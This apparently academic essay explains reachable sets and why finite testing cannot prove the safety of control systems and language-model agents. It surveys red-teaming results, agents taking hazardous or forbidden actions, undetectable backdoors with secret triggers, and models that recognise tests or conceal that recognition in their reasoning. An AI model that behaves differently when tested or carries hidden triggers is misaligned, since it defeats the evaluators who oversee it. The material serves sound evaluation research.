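# Sampling Trajectories to Approximate Reachable Sets: What Finite Testing Can and Cannot Show About Safety

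## Reachable sets and what a sampled trajectory shows

In control theory, the reachable set of a system is the set of all states it can reach from its permitted starting points, under its permitted inputs, within a given time. Many safety requirements have the form "never enter this region". For example, a drone must not hit a building, and a booking assistant must not give one passenger's details to another. If the reachable set doesn't overlap the forbidden region, the system meets the requirement. Otherwise, the system can break it, even if it never has.

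Engineers can seldom compute a reachable set exactly. Wetzlinger, Kochdumper and colleagues (2022) note in *Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets* that exact computation works only in rare special cases, even for linear systems, the best-behaved class. So engineers run the system many times, or simulate it, and look at where the runs go. People who test language models do much the same when they send a model thousands of prompts and read the replies. When they deliberately try to make the model misbehave, to find its failures before release, this is called red teaming. In either case, the tester must use a finite list of runs to draw conclusions about a set that is usually far too large to list.

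### The definitions, for a differential equation

Take a system that obeys a differential equation $x' = f(x, u)$. The state $x$ is the list of numbers that, together with the inputs, settles what the system does next. For a car it might hold position and speed. The dynamics $f$ give the rate at which the state changes. The input $u$ is whatever acts on the system from outside while it runs, such as steering or wind. The tester fixes a set $X_0$ of starting states, a set $U$ of allowed inputs and a horizon $T$, which is how long each run lasts. One start and one sequence of inputs produce one trajectory, or run, and $x(t; x_0, u)$ is where that run stands at time $t$. The reachable set is then

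$$R = \{\, x(t; x_0, u) \;:\; x_0 \in X_0,\ u(s) \in U \text{ for all } s,\ 0 \le t \le T \,\}.$$

The unsafe set $B$ holds the states that the specification forbids, and a violation is a run that enters $B$.

The definition of a reachable set does not involve probability. The tutorial *Algorithmic Verification of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* (2014) stresses that the analyst lists which disturbances are possible without assigning them likelihoods. A gust that comes once a century therefore counts as much as a daily breeze.

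The reachable set depends on which unknown quantities can change during a run and which stay fixed. *Sampling-based Reachability Analysis* (Lew and Pavone, 2020) gives the example of a quadrotor carrying a payload of uncertain mass in severe wind. The wind can change during the flight, but the mass can't. The paper also gives a toy version in discrete steps, where the state starts at 1 and each step multiplies it by an unknown factor $\theta$, which is either 1 or 2. If $\theta$ keeps its value throughout the run, the states reachable after two steps are 1 and 4. If the analyst mistakenly lets $\theta$ change between steps, the computed set also includes 2, although no real two-step run can end there.

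### The same definitions for a dialogue

A conversation with a language model fits this scheme if time is measured in turns instead of seconds. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) gives the example of a customer who asks a model to book a flight to Boston. The model asks whether the customer prefers morning or afternoon, and the customer asks for a morning flight and a window seat. The state is the sequence $(u_1, r_1, \ldots, u_t, r_t)$ of user messages and model responses so far. The input is the user's next message, and the dynamics are the model reading the text and adding a reply. For an agent, a model that acts through tools such as a web browser, the tools' outputs are also inputs. The starting set contains the opening instructions the service's operator might give, the horizon is a number of turns, and the unsafe set might contain every transcript in which the model reveals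 another passenger's passport number.

The tester chooses how wide a set of messages to allow. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) restricts the user to messages within a stated distance of a reference message. Users of a public chatbot can send any text within the input length limit.

Testers often care more about some feature of a reply than its exact wording. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a readout map, a fixed rule that turns each reply into a value, such as its length, a formality score between 0 and 1, or a label like "toxic". The paper's reachable set contains every value that some user inputs can lead the model to. In a safety test, the relevant value is the verdict on whether the run contains a violation, and the scorer is the person, program or model that gives the verdict.

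Language models also bring complications that a differential equation doesn't have. A user can put forbidden words into a transcript by typing them, so *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) counts only what the model generates. Randomness is harder to deal with. A model usually picks each token (a word or a piece of one) at random from a distribution, and unless the software excludes unlikely tokens, every token has some positive probability. Every text of finite length is then technically reachable, so reachability no longer distinguishes one text from another. Bhargava and colleagues avoid this by having the model always pick the most likely token, so that the reply depends only on the prompt. Cheng and colleagues keep the randomness but discard any outcome whose probability falls below a threshold set by the method's user. Their method therefore tests whether an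 outcome happens often enough to count, rather than whether it can happen at all, and the result depends on how the tester samples the prompts.

### Why samples give a lower bound

Suppose a tester carries out $N$ runs, each starting in $X_0$ with inputs from $U$. Let $S_N$ be the set of all states these runs visit.

1. $S_N \subseteq R$. Take any point of $S_N$. Some run visited it, and that run had an allowed start and allowed inputs, so the point satisfies the definition of $R$.
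2. $S_N \subseteq S_{N+1}$. Another run can add points and cannot remove any.
3. Let $g$ be any number that measures how bad a state is. The largest value of $g$ over a subset cannot exceed its largest value over the whole set, so $\max_{S_N} g \le \sup_R g$. By step 2, the left-hand side never falls as $N$ grows.

So the samples form an inner approximation, a set that lies inside the reachable set and can only grow towards it. The worst value the tester has seen is a lower bound on the true worst value.

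The proof requires only that the real system could perform each recorded run, a condition that a bad simulator can violate. The runs need not be independent, the tester may choose them by intuition or with an optimiser, and $f$ may be a black box.

Bhargava and colleagues applied the inclusion to three open models, Falcon-7b, Llama-7b and Falcon-40b. They searched for short prompts that would make a model continue a Wikipedia passage with a chosen token. With prompts of at most ten tokens, they could reach the passage's actual next token more than 97% of the time, and they succeeded at least 85% of the time when the target was one of the 75 tokens the model had rated most likely. Some of the tokens ranked least likely became the model's top choice with prompts of four tokens or fewer. Bhargava and colleagues correctly call these results a lower bound on the contents of the reachable set.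 A prompt that works proves that its target token is reachable, but the search may miss working prompts for other tokens, so the true percentages may be higher.

### One run against every run

A violation is possible exactly when some start $x_0$, input sequence $u$ and time $t$ give $x(t; x_0, u) \in B$, which means that $R \cap B$ is not empty. A single run that enters $B$ proves this, and later runs that avoid $B$ do not change the result.

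The claim "no violation is possible" means that $R \cap B = \varnothing$, where $R$ covers every start, every input sequence and every moment. $N$ clean runs establish only that $S_N \cap B = \varnothing$. This is weaker because the runs usually leave nearly all of $R$ unvisited, and the unvisited part may still meet $B$. *Algorithmic Verification of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* observes that each simulation covers one initial condition and one input signal, while there are uncountably many possible disturbances.

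The best-known statement of this asymmetry is in Edsger Dijkstra's *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970): "Program testing can be used to show the presence of bugs ..." Dijkstra offered it as the corollary of an argument about hardware. A machine at his university had a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. There are $2^{54}$ possible multiplications, each took tens of microseconds, and trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. Any feasible test therefore covers a negligible fraction of the cases, and whole classes of critical multiplications may escape it. Dijkstra concluded that nobody can convincingly show a mechanism to be correct while treating it as a black box, and that one has to reason from its internal structure instead. In his Turing Award lecture, *The Humble Programmer* (1972), he said that testing can be "a very effective way" to find bugs but is "hopelessly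 inadequate" for ruling them out.

The online commentary *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* describes an exception. If a function has finitely many inputs, a tester can try them all, and finding no failures proves that there are none. A language model that always picks the most likely token, with a cap on message length, has finitely many inputs, but too many to test in practice. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ possible messages of exactly ten tokens in a single turn.

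### A system with a known answer

To see how far a lower bound can lie from the truth, it helps to have a system whose reachable set is known. Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, study points in a plane whose horizontal coordinate obeys $x' = x^2$ while the vertical one stands still. The horizontal motion is enough here. Let the start $x(0)$ be uniform on the interval $[1, 3]$, let there be no inputs, and let the horizon be $T = 0.32$. The equation has the solution

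$$x(T) = \frac{x(0)}{1 - 0.32\,x(0)}.$$

A larger starting state always gives a larger endpoint, so the endpoints fill the interval from $1/0.68 \approx 1.47$ to $3/0.04 = 75$. Because the speed grows with the square of the state, the top of the range is stretched most, and a run from 2 ends at about 5.6 while a run from 3 ends at 75. The maximum also depends strongly on the horizon, falling to about 5.8 at half the horizon, $T = 0.16$. At $t = 1/3$, the run from 3 goes to infinity.

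A tester who doesn't know the formula draws $N$ starts uniformly from $[1, 3]$ and keeps the largest endpoint. The largest start has expected value $3 - 2/(N+1)$, and a run from that value ends as follows.

| Runs $N$ | Expected largest start | Endpoint from that start | Shortfall from 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.818 | 28.7 | 46.3 |
| 100 | 2.980 | 64.3 | 10.7 |
| 1,000 | 2.998 | 73.8 | 1.2 |

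These figures are typical. A particular test may do better or worse, but its largest endpoint cannot exceed 75. Because the formula curves upwards, the average largest endpoint is somewhat higher than the value in the third column.

Suppose the specification forbids any value above 70. The system is unsafe, because every start above about 2.991 leads to a forbidden value. These starts make up 0.43% of the interval. Tests with the results in the first two rows find no violation, and only the test with 1,000 runs finds one. In the test with 100 runs, the highest start is within 0.02 of the worst possible start, but its endpoint is still 10.7 below the highest reachable value.

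Liu and colleagues measured the same effect in the plane. They compared the sampled endpoints with the true reachable set using the Hausdorff distance, the largest distance from a point in either set to the nearest point in the other. With the number of samples held constant, this distance grew sharply as the horizon approached 1/3.

### What happens when the gaps are filled

The reachable set in this example is a solid interval, but a thousand sampled trajectories give only a thousand endpoints in it. Filling in the space between sampled endpoints can add states that the system cannot reach, in which case the result is no longer a lower bound on the reachable set.

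Suppose every run starts on the segment from $(1, 0)$ to $(2, 0)$ and moves around the origin at a constant distance, with a time horizon that allows one full turn. The reachable set is then a ring of all points between 1 and 2 units from the origin. A tester samples some points on the ring and takes their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains them. Three points evenly spaced around the ring give a triangle with the origin inside it. If a mast stands at the origin, a tester who treats the triangle as the reachable set will report a collision that cannot happen. The triangle also leaves out most of the ring, so it isn't an upper bound on the reachable set.

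Lew and Pavone deliberately take the convex hull of the samples. They prove that, as the number of runs grows, this hull converges to the hull of the reachable set, provided the random draws have some chance of reaching every part of the set. When the reachable set is not convex, that limit is larger than the set itself. They argue that the excess does little harm when planning a path around obstacles, because planning software usually works with convex hulls anyway. If the reachable set is convex, the hull of the samples stays inside it. On the line, for example, the interval between the smallest and largest sampled endpoints is a valid inner approximation of the interval from 1.47 to 75.

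Another common method puts a small ball around each sample. The estimate can then extend beyond the reachable set by up to the radius of the balls. With a radius of 2, an endpoint of 73.8 becomes 75.8, which the system cannot reach. The estimate can also still be too small, since an endpoint of 64.3 becomes 66.3, which is far below the true value.

Cheng and colleagues pad their samples in this way when the readout is a continuous score. Suppose a policy forbids formality scores above 0.80, the highest score in the test is 0.78, and the margin is 0.05. The padded estimate extends to 0.83, even though no conversation broke the rule. They add no padding for labels such as toxic and non-toxic, so every label in the estimate came from an actual run. A tester who claims a violation has to be able to produce a run that broke the rule, because a point in the padding is only a guess.

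### Outer approximations

An outer approximation is a set $O$ that contains all of $R$, whereas a set of samples is contained in $R$. If $O$ does not meet $B$, then $R$ doesn't either, and the system is safe for every start and every input. If $O$ does meet $B$, the check is inconclusive, because the overlap may lie entirely outside $R$. In Lew and Pavone's multiplication example, the outer approximation {1, 2, 4} contains the true set {1, 4}. If the specification forbids 3, the approximation proves safety. If it forbids 2, the approximation includes a forbidden state that no run can reach, which engineers call a spurious counterexample.

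Methods for computing outer approximations propagate whole sets of states forward in time, whereas a simulation propagates one state, and they need some knowledge of the dynamics to do so. Wetzlinger and colleagues' program for linear systems refines both an outer and an inner approximation until either the outer one lies entirely outside the unsafe region or the inner one intersects it.

The system $x' = x^2$ shows what an outer bound and sampled runs each contribute. Suppose that some method establishes, without solving the equation, that no run exceeds 90 by $T = 0.32$, and that the highest value reached in a test of 1,000 runs is 73.8. The true maximum then lies between 73.8 and 90. The outer bound proves that the system stays within a limit of 100, and the run that reached 73.8 proves that it can exceed a limit of 70. A limit of 80 remains undecided. The system does stay within that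 limit, since its true maximum is 75, but proving this would take a tighter outer bound, not more runs.

For language models, outer bounds are much harder to obtain than samples. Bhargava and colleagues prove one for a self-attention head, a small component of a language model that passes information between tokens. Their upper bound limits what someone who controls part of the head's input can make it output. Their results for complete models are all lower bounds, which rest on prompts that worked.

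## Deciding what the runs can cover

Sampled runs always lie inside a reachable set, but the tester decides which one. Before testing, the tester chooses the version of the system, the allowed inputs, the length of each run, when to check the state, and how to sample initial states and inputs. Each choice leaves some behaviour untested. If no run shows a violation, that result gives no evidence about the untested behaviour, and neither would more runs with the same choices.

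### System version and tools

The dynamics $f$ describe one particular system. For a product built on a language model, they cover the model's weights, the operator's instructions, any filters, and the tools the model can call. If the developer changes one of these after the test, users get a system with a different reachable set.

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) measured how much difference the interface alone can make. Its eleven tasks each pair an innocent instruction with a hazard in the scene. In one, an operator asks a laboratory robot to put anything that needs to stay cold in the fridge, but one of the items is a *Salmonella* culture and the fridge is for reagents. Alt tested six models on each task in six settings, from a chat question about an imagined robot to direct control of a simulated robot arm, with the same information about the hazard every time. In chat, the models chose the hazardous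 action in 14% of runs, counting those in which they gave way after the operator insisted, compared with 47% in the simulator.

The three models with publicly available weights account for the whole increase in the average, and one of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, went from 2% to 80%. Alt found no measurable change in the three closed models. A tester who had only the chat results could not have predicted this difference, because in chat DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was as safe as OpenAI's models.

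The more realistic setting isn't always the more dangerous one. When Alt asked the models to have a candle lit under a nearby curtain, they went ahead in 57 of 60 runs if they saw a single picture of the scene, but in only 14 of 60 if they worked through the task step by step from a text description. So a tester can't assume that testing one setting covers the others.

### Allowed inputs

The input set $U$ determines which users the test represents. If every test message is in English and every conversation ends after one reply, the test can't find failures in other languages or on later turns. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who build or evaluate red-teaming datasets. They conclude that these practitioners' ideas of risk lead them to overlook the context of use, the type of interaction and the particular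 user. They also note that most such datasets rely on English prompts. Interviews can help explain how these gaps arise, but they can't measure how many violations the tests miss as a result.

Runs also cover less when the simulated user can't react to the model. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models as agents with access to tools such as files and messages, while a second model played a user trying to lead them into breaking a policy. In one version the simulated user read the agent's latest reply before writing the next message, and in the other it didn't. Reading the replies raised the rate of unsafe runs for every model, for example from 1% to 4% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 11% to 22% for GPT-4o.

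The reachable set is the same in both versions, because a user who reacts can only send sequences of messages that $U$ already allows. But nobody can try every sequence, and a script written in advance will seldom contain the right reply to a particular refusal.

### The horizon

A short horizon can completely hide a violation, as it does for the system $x' = x^2$ from the previous section, with its limit of 70. The system's maximum is 75 at $T = 0.32$ but only about 5.8 at $T = 0.16$, so a test that stops at $T = 0.16$ will find no violation even if it tries every possible start. A test that stops at $t = 0.31$ will also miss it, because the highest value by then is about 43, and the run from 3, the highest start, doesn't pass 70 until $t \approx 0.319$. A formal proof of safety up to $T = 0.16$ would be correct, but it wouldn't cover the later violation either.

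Agents show a milder version of this effect. Asif and colleagues scored the same test configurations after one, four and eight turns and at the end of the run, which came after 14.7 turns on average. Results for five of the models are below.

| Model | Unsafe after 1 turn | After 4 turns | After 8 turns | Full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 4% |
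| GPT-4o | 5% | 11% | 17% | 22% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12% | 24% | 33% | 41% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 18% | 35% | 47% | 58% |

A one-turn test would have found no failures in GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 4.6. Asif and colleagues also traced 16 unsafe runs turn by turn. None had failed by the fourth turn, half had failed by the eleventh, and the last failed at the nineteenth.

A longer horizon can raise the rate of some kinds of failure more than others. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework that generates test scenarios for agents, allowing more turns raised the unsafe rate from 62.9% to 80.0% in the category for instability over long tasks. The combined rate for the other 14 categories rose only from 30.9% to 35.5%, and some of them showed small or inconsistent changes.

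Long runs can go wrong without an attacker. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, studied agents that take an action forbidden by a rule the user stated many turns earlier. With cooperative users, this happened at a rate of 11.5% for GPT-5.5. They also prove a result about what happens as runs grow longer. Let $h_t$ be the probability that turn $t$ brings a violation, given that all earlier turns were safe. The probability that a run is still clean after $T$ turns is

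$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} (1 - h_t) \;\le\; \exp\Big(-\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t\Big).$$

If the $h_t$ stay above some sequence whose sum grows without limit, the right-hand side goes to zero, and a violation becomes certain in the long run. For example, with a constant hazard of 1% per turn, 82% of runs are clean after 20 turns but only 5% after 300. If the hazard starts at 1% and halves every turn, the chance of ever seeing a violation stays below 2%. A tester who only has runs of 20 turns can't learn from them what the hazard does after turn 20, and so can't use them to settle whether the theorem's condition holds.

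### Agent runs that end early

Many agent tests stop a run when it hits a cap on tokens, turns or time. If the agent must work towards the feared outcome, such as breaking into a computer system, a tight cap can make the agent look incapable of it. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models far larger token budgets than testers usually allow. On 12 research-level problems from the FrontierMath benchmark, increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points on average. On a set of hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving when they reached the cap of 50 million tokens. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, a budget hundreds of times the usual one barely improved scores.

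These measure capability rather than violations, but the same caps apply to safety tests. A run that hits the cap shows only what the agent does up to that point.

A run that stops at its token limit doesn't show that the model would have succeeded with more tokens. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a joint testing exercise in which one model hit its limit on about 81% of the tasks it failed in Cybench, another set of hacking exercises. A much larger budget barely improved its results. Testers can count interrupted runs separately instead of assuming how they would have ended. Asif and colleagues do this, labeling runs "indeterminate" when a tool failure or other interruption ends them early.

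### The time step

A tester may follow a run to the end but check its state only at intervals. Suppose a logger records the run of $x' = x^2$ that starts at 3 every 0.1 time units. The log reads 3, 4.3, 7.5 and 30. The state then reaches 75 at the horizon, $t = 0.32$, before the next entry is due at $t = 0.4$. The state is above 70 for only about the last 0.001 time units, so even a logger a hundred times as fast could miss this unless it also records the endpoint.

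Simulators add their own error because they also advance in steps. The simplest method, Euler's, keeps the speed constant during each step. With four steps of 0.08, it takes the run from 3 to 3.72, then 4.83, 6.69 and finally 10.3, but the true endpoint is 75. The test therefore found no violation, even though it included the worst possible start. A simulator that overshoots would report violations that can't occur in the real system.

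An agent, unlike a chatbot, may carry out dozens of actions before it writes its final reply. A scorer who reads only that reply will miss an agent that sent a customer file to the wrong address and then wrote a harmless summary. Alt's programs therefore check the simulated world throughout each run as well as at the end. Asif and colleagues likewise score the tool calls the agent executed and the resulting changes, instead of relying on its final message.

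### Decoding randomness

The system also includes the rule a model uses to pick its next token, and Cheng and colleagues treat this rule as part of the dynamics. If a tester sets the model to always pick the most likely token but the public service picks tokens at random, the test covers only one reply per prompt, and users will receive many others.

Random sampling during the test narrows this gap but doesn't close it. If a prompt leads to a violation in 20% of replies, a tester who draws one reply has an 80% chance of seeing nothing wrong. With five independent replies, the chance is still 33%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) cites an example from the published documentation for Claude 2. Anthropic drew five replies to each prompt, and one of the prompts it flagged had disrupted the model in only about half of the replies.

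Asif and colleagues ran each configuration repeatedly and counted those that failed at least once. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share rose from 3% with one run to 8% with five, and for GPT-4o from 23% to 42%. Some of this increase comes from the simulated user, whose messages also varied between runs. Alt's tests, by contrast, kept object positions fixed within each task, so the ten repeats differed only in the model's random choices.

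### The sampling law

Even when a test allows every input that users can send, its results depend on the sampling law, the probability distribution from which the tester draws starting states and inputs. If an input causes a violation exactly when it lies in some region $A$ of the input space, the violation rate is $Q(A)$ under the test's sampling law $Q$ and $P(A)$ under the distribution $P$ of real use, and these two rates need not be close.

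Kaur uses this construction to show that a clean result under one distribution of prompts places no upper bound on the violation rate under another. For example, a model might misbehave whenever the user writes in Portuguese. If the tester draws prompts from a source in which one message in a million is Portuguese, a test of 10,000 prompts has a 99% chance of being clean. But if the operator launches the service in Brazil, where nine messages in ten are Portuguese, the model will misbehave in 90% of conversations. The error bounds that a later section derives for clean results would apply here only to the tester's prompts.

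To apply a test result to deployment, the tester needs an assumption that links the test distribution $Q$ to the deployment distribution $P$. One such assumption is that no region is more than $c$ times as likely in deployment as in the test, so $P(A) \le c\,Q(A)$ for every region $A$. The violation rate in deployment is then at most $c$ times the rate in the test. In the Portuguese example, $c$ would have to be at least 900,000, which is too large for the bound to be useful.

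Kaur also measured how far two well-known benchmarks are from ordinary use. AdvBench has 520 prompts and HarmBench 400, both written to elicit harmful replies. Kaur compared them with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of the public's conversations with chatbots, first by the words in each prompt and then by a neural network's numerical summary of its meaning. The similarity of the benchmark prompts to one another was 0.18 by words and 0.19 by meaning. Their similarity to the real queries was less than a third as high, at 0.057 and 0.055. The two benchmarks were also about as far from each other as from the real queries, so using both doesn't bring a tester much closer to ordinary traffic.

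Kaur cautions that ordinary traffic is not attack traffic. A benchmark of attacks should differ from everyday questions, and it might closely resemble what real attackers send. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle this. The figures also compare prompts rather than the model's behaviour, so they show that the test law differs from the law of ordinary use, but not how much the violation rate differs between them.

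### Hidden triggers

A tester who suspected the fault in the Portuguese example could confirm it with a single message. An attacker can make a fault much harder to find by planting a backdoor in a model during its training. A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a program for approving loans. The bank tests the program on applications it has kept aside and finds it as accurate as promised. But the company holds a secret key that lets it slightly alter any application so that the program approves it. The program can stay accurate only if such altered applications almost never occur in ordinary data, so random spot checks will miss them.

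Their main result is that a deliberate search can also fail. One of their constructions uses digital signatures, which let the holder of a secret key mark a message so that others can check the mark but not forge it. The altered program checks each input for a valid mark and changes its answer when it finds one. Someone who can only submit inputs and read the answers would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the altered program and the original disagree. If secure signatures exist, as cryptographers believe, no search that finishes in a reasonable time can do this. A violation is reachable, and the attacker can produce it at will, but the tester has no practical way to find it.

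Goldwasser and colleagues show that access to the program's internals doesn't solve the problem for two simple kinds of model, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers think. One is a network with a single hidden layer. The other, random Fourier features, learns from a fixed set of random transformations of the input. The guarantees apply to classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and hold only against observers with realistic computing power.

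*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) later extended these results to a wider class of networks and applied similar techniques to language models. But it assumes that even the honest trainer scrambles the finished model with a cryptographic method called indistinguishability obfuscation. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, call this approach far from practical.

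Bogdanov and colleagues' construction works for deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, with restrictions on the later layers and the form of the inputs. The honest and altered networks are so close statistically that even a tester with unlimited computing power could barely tell them apart. The backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs for which the network gives nearly identical outputs. Bogdanov and colleagues also identify a weakness in one of the 2022 constructions for inspectable models that lets someone without the key produce misleading inputs at least as strong as the owner's.

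None of these theorems covers a language model that an ordinary developer trained in the ordinary way, and an opposing result shows that a defender can sometimes recover a common kind of backdoor. Many attackers poison the training data by adding examples that pair a trigger with the behaviour they want. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, points out that a training procedure that installs a trigger rule from labelled examples has learned the rule from those examples. A defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can therefore recover the rule by repeating the training. The proof applies when the rule enters the training only through the labels. The defender also needs examples that contain the trigger, and Kaneko leaves open how to get them.

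Plain sampling is an unreliable way to find text that triggers a backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports drawing 512 texts, without a prompt, from a model with a backdoor connected to Harry Potter. Only one text was related to Harry Potter, and it would not have triggered the backdoor. A Microsoft scanner relies on samples of this kind because models sometimes reproduce trigger text memorised in training. It has done better on other models, finding 36 of 41 poisoned models with fixed-output backdoors and raising no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). However, the scanner has no formal guarantee.

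Another approach is to examine the weights without running the model. The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) recovered part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small language models. Against an attacker who had adapted to the method, it recovered nothing in 16 cases. A tester who doesn't trust the source of a model has good reason to use tools like these because they can catch careless attackers, but a trigger may still be there if they find nothing.

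### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. An artificial scenario or an exam-like question can serve as the cue, so no attacker has to plant one. The runs then cover the model's behaviour in tests but not in ordinary use.

Suppose a model breaks a rule in 1% of real conversations but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of the test runs, the measured violation rate will be 0.1%. If it recognises all of them, the test will find no violations, however many runs it includes. Testing can also overstate the true rate, since a model that thinks a scenario is simulated may misbehave because nothing real is at stake.

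Current models are fairly good at telling tests from real use when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use and asked which were which. Each model's score is the probability that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three closed-model families, the newest model scored highest. However, the question itself may introduce the idea of a test, the models may not answer honestly, and the real transcripts came from public sources that may not match any company's traffic. Li and colleagues also measured only whether models can recognise a test, not whether they do so unasked or act on it.

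Developers often check the model's written reasoning for signs that it recognizes a test, but this method is becoming less reliable. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. When the institute asked after the interaction, version 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and version 4.6 identified them 45.5% of the time. But the rate at which the model mentioned a test unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so a tester who relied on unprompted remarks would have concluded that recognition was becoming rarer.

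Donnelly and colleagues then tried to detect test recognition from the model's internal activity. They trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to add a particular symbol to its answer whenever it judged a prompt to be a test, while avoiding any mention of tests in its reasoning. They then checked whether three families of methods for reading internal activity could predict the symbol. None did so reliably, although they consider this an easy case. How often the symbol appeared also depended heavily on the benchmark, so a recognition rate from one test is a poor guide to the rate on another. When the instructions told the model that it belonged to the family of models that uses the symbol, it marked 99.7% of its answers on the multiple-choice exam MMLU but only 5.0% on HarmBench.

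It is less clear whether recognising a test changes what models do. Donnelly and colleagues cite studies in which models that mention a test tend to behave more safely, and another in which adding or removing such remarks had little effect on the answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that the ability to recognise a test and the ability to act on that recognition vary independently. It also describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. The experiment shows that a model can behave differently when tested and that a tester can sometimes get around this, but this remedy requires access to the model's internals.

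A tester without such access can try to make the test look more like ordinary work. In early versions of Alt's benchmark, models often suspected a test when the hazard came first, so Alt placed one or two harmless tasks before each hazardous one. Sometimes models suspect a test too often for testers to work around it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its results unreliable.

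## When a run shows a violation

A single run that enters the unsafe set proves that the system can enter it, however little of the reachable set the other runs covered. But it proves this only for the version of the system tested, from that starting state and under those inputs.

A recorded run can prove a violation only if the requirement can be broken in a finite time. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) separate safety properties, which forbid some bad event, from liveness properties, which require a good event to happen eventually. A single run in which a drone hits a building refutes "the drone never hits a building", but no finite run can refute "the drone eventually returns to base", because the drone might return after the recording stops. Adding a deadline makes the second requirement possible to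 refute. If the drone must be back within 30 minutes, a run in which it is still out after 31 minutes is a violation.

Even then, a mistake in the input, the verdict, the record, the arithmetic or the simulator can produce a violation that isn't real.

### The input

The run counts only if its initial state and inputs belong to the sets $X_0$ and $U$ that the tester fixed. Search programs often produce runs that fall outside these sets. In a driving test where the program controls the other cars, the easiest way to cause a crash may be to make one swerve across the road into the test vehicle. Corso and colleagues describe work that penalises such inputs so that the simulated drivers obey traffic law. A penalty discourages bad inputs but doesn't rule them out, so someone still has to check the resulting run.

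Tests of language models have the same problem when an attack changes something users can't control. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that a jailbreak, a technique for getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse, may alter the operator's instructions or the rule for picking tokens as well as the user's message. In one experiment, they sent 160 prompts to Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each, at a temperature of 2.0, a setting that makes unlikely tokens much more probable. For 83% of the prompts, at least one reply counted as a successful jailbreak. This result is relevant to an open model, which anyone can run at any temperature, but it doesn't show a violation in a chatbot whose operator fixes the temperature at a lower value.

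### The verdict

A reported violation may come from an error in the scorer, or from a rule that doesn't match the harm. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes tests of a self-driving Lincoln, running the open-source Apollo software, with a pedestrian dummy that hesitates partway across the road. The rule required the centre of the car to stay more than 2.5 metres from the centre of the pedestrian. The car's front bumper is 2.1 metres from its centre, but its side is 0.95 metres from it. If the centres are 2.4 metres apart, and we ignore the pedestrian's width, the gap is 30 centimetres when the pedestrian is directly in front of the car and almost 1.5 metres when the pedestrian is directly beside it. Both cases break the rule, but only the one in front is a near-collision.

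Text leaves more room for disagreement. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. They then ran eight scorers from those papers on the same replies, 1,040 of which came from two Llama models under an attack that appends an optimised string of characters to a harmful request. The first author read all 1,040 and judged 48 to be successful attacks. Four of the scorers compare with the first author's judgements as follows:

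| Scorer | Replies flagged | Flagged, but harmless to the human reader | Successes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching of refusal phrases | 68 | 27 | 7 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 65 | 20 | 3 |
| HarmBench classifier | 33 | 6 | 21 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 58 | 45 | 35 |

Phrase matching counts every reply that lacks a stock refusal as a successful attack. This included a reply in which a model answered a request for fake news with a joke about a pizza-powered Tesla and added that it was false. OpenAI Moderation classifies the reply without the request, and it flagged refusals that merely mentioned bombs.

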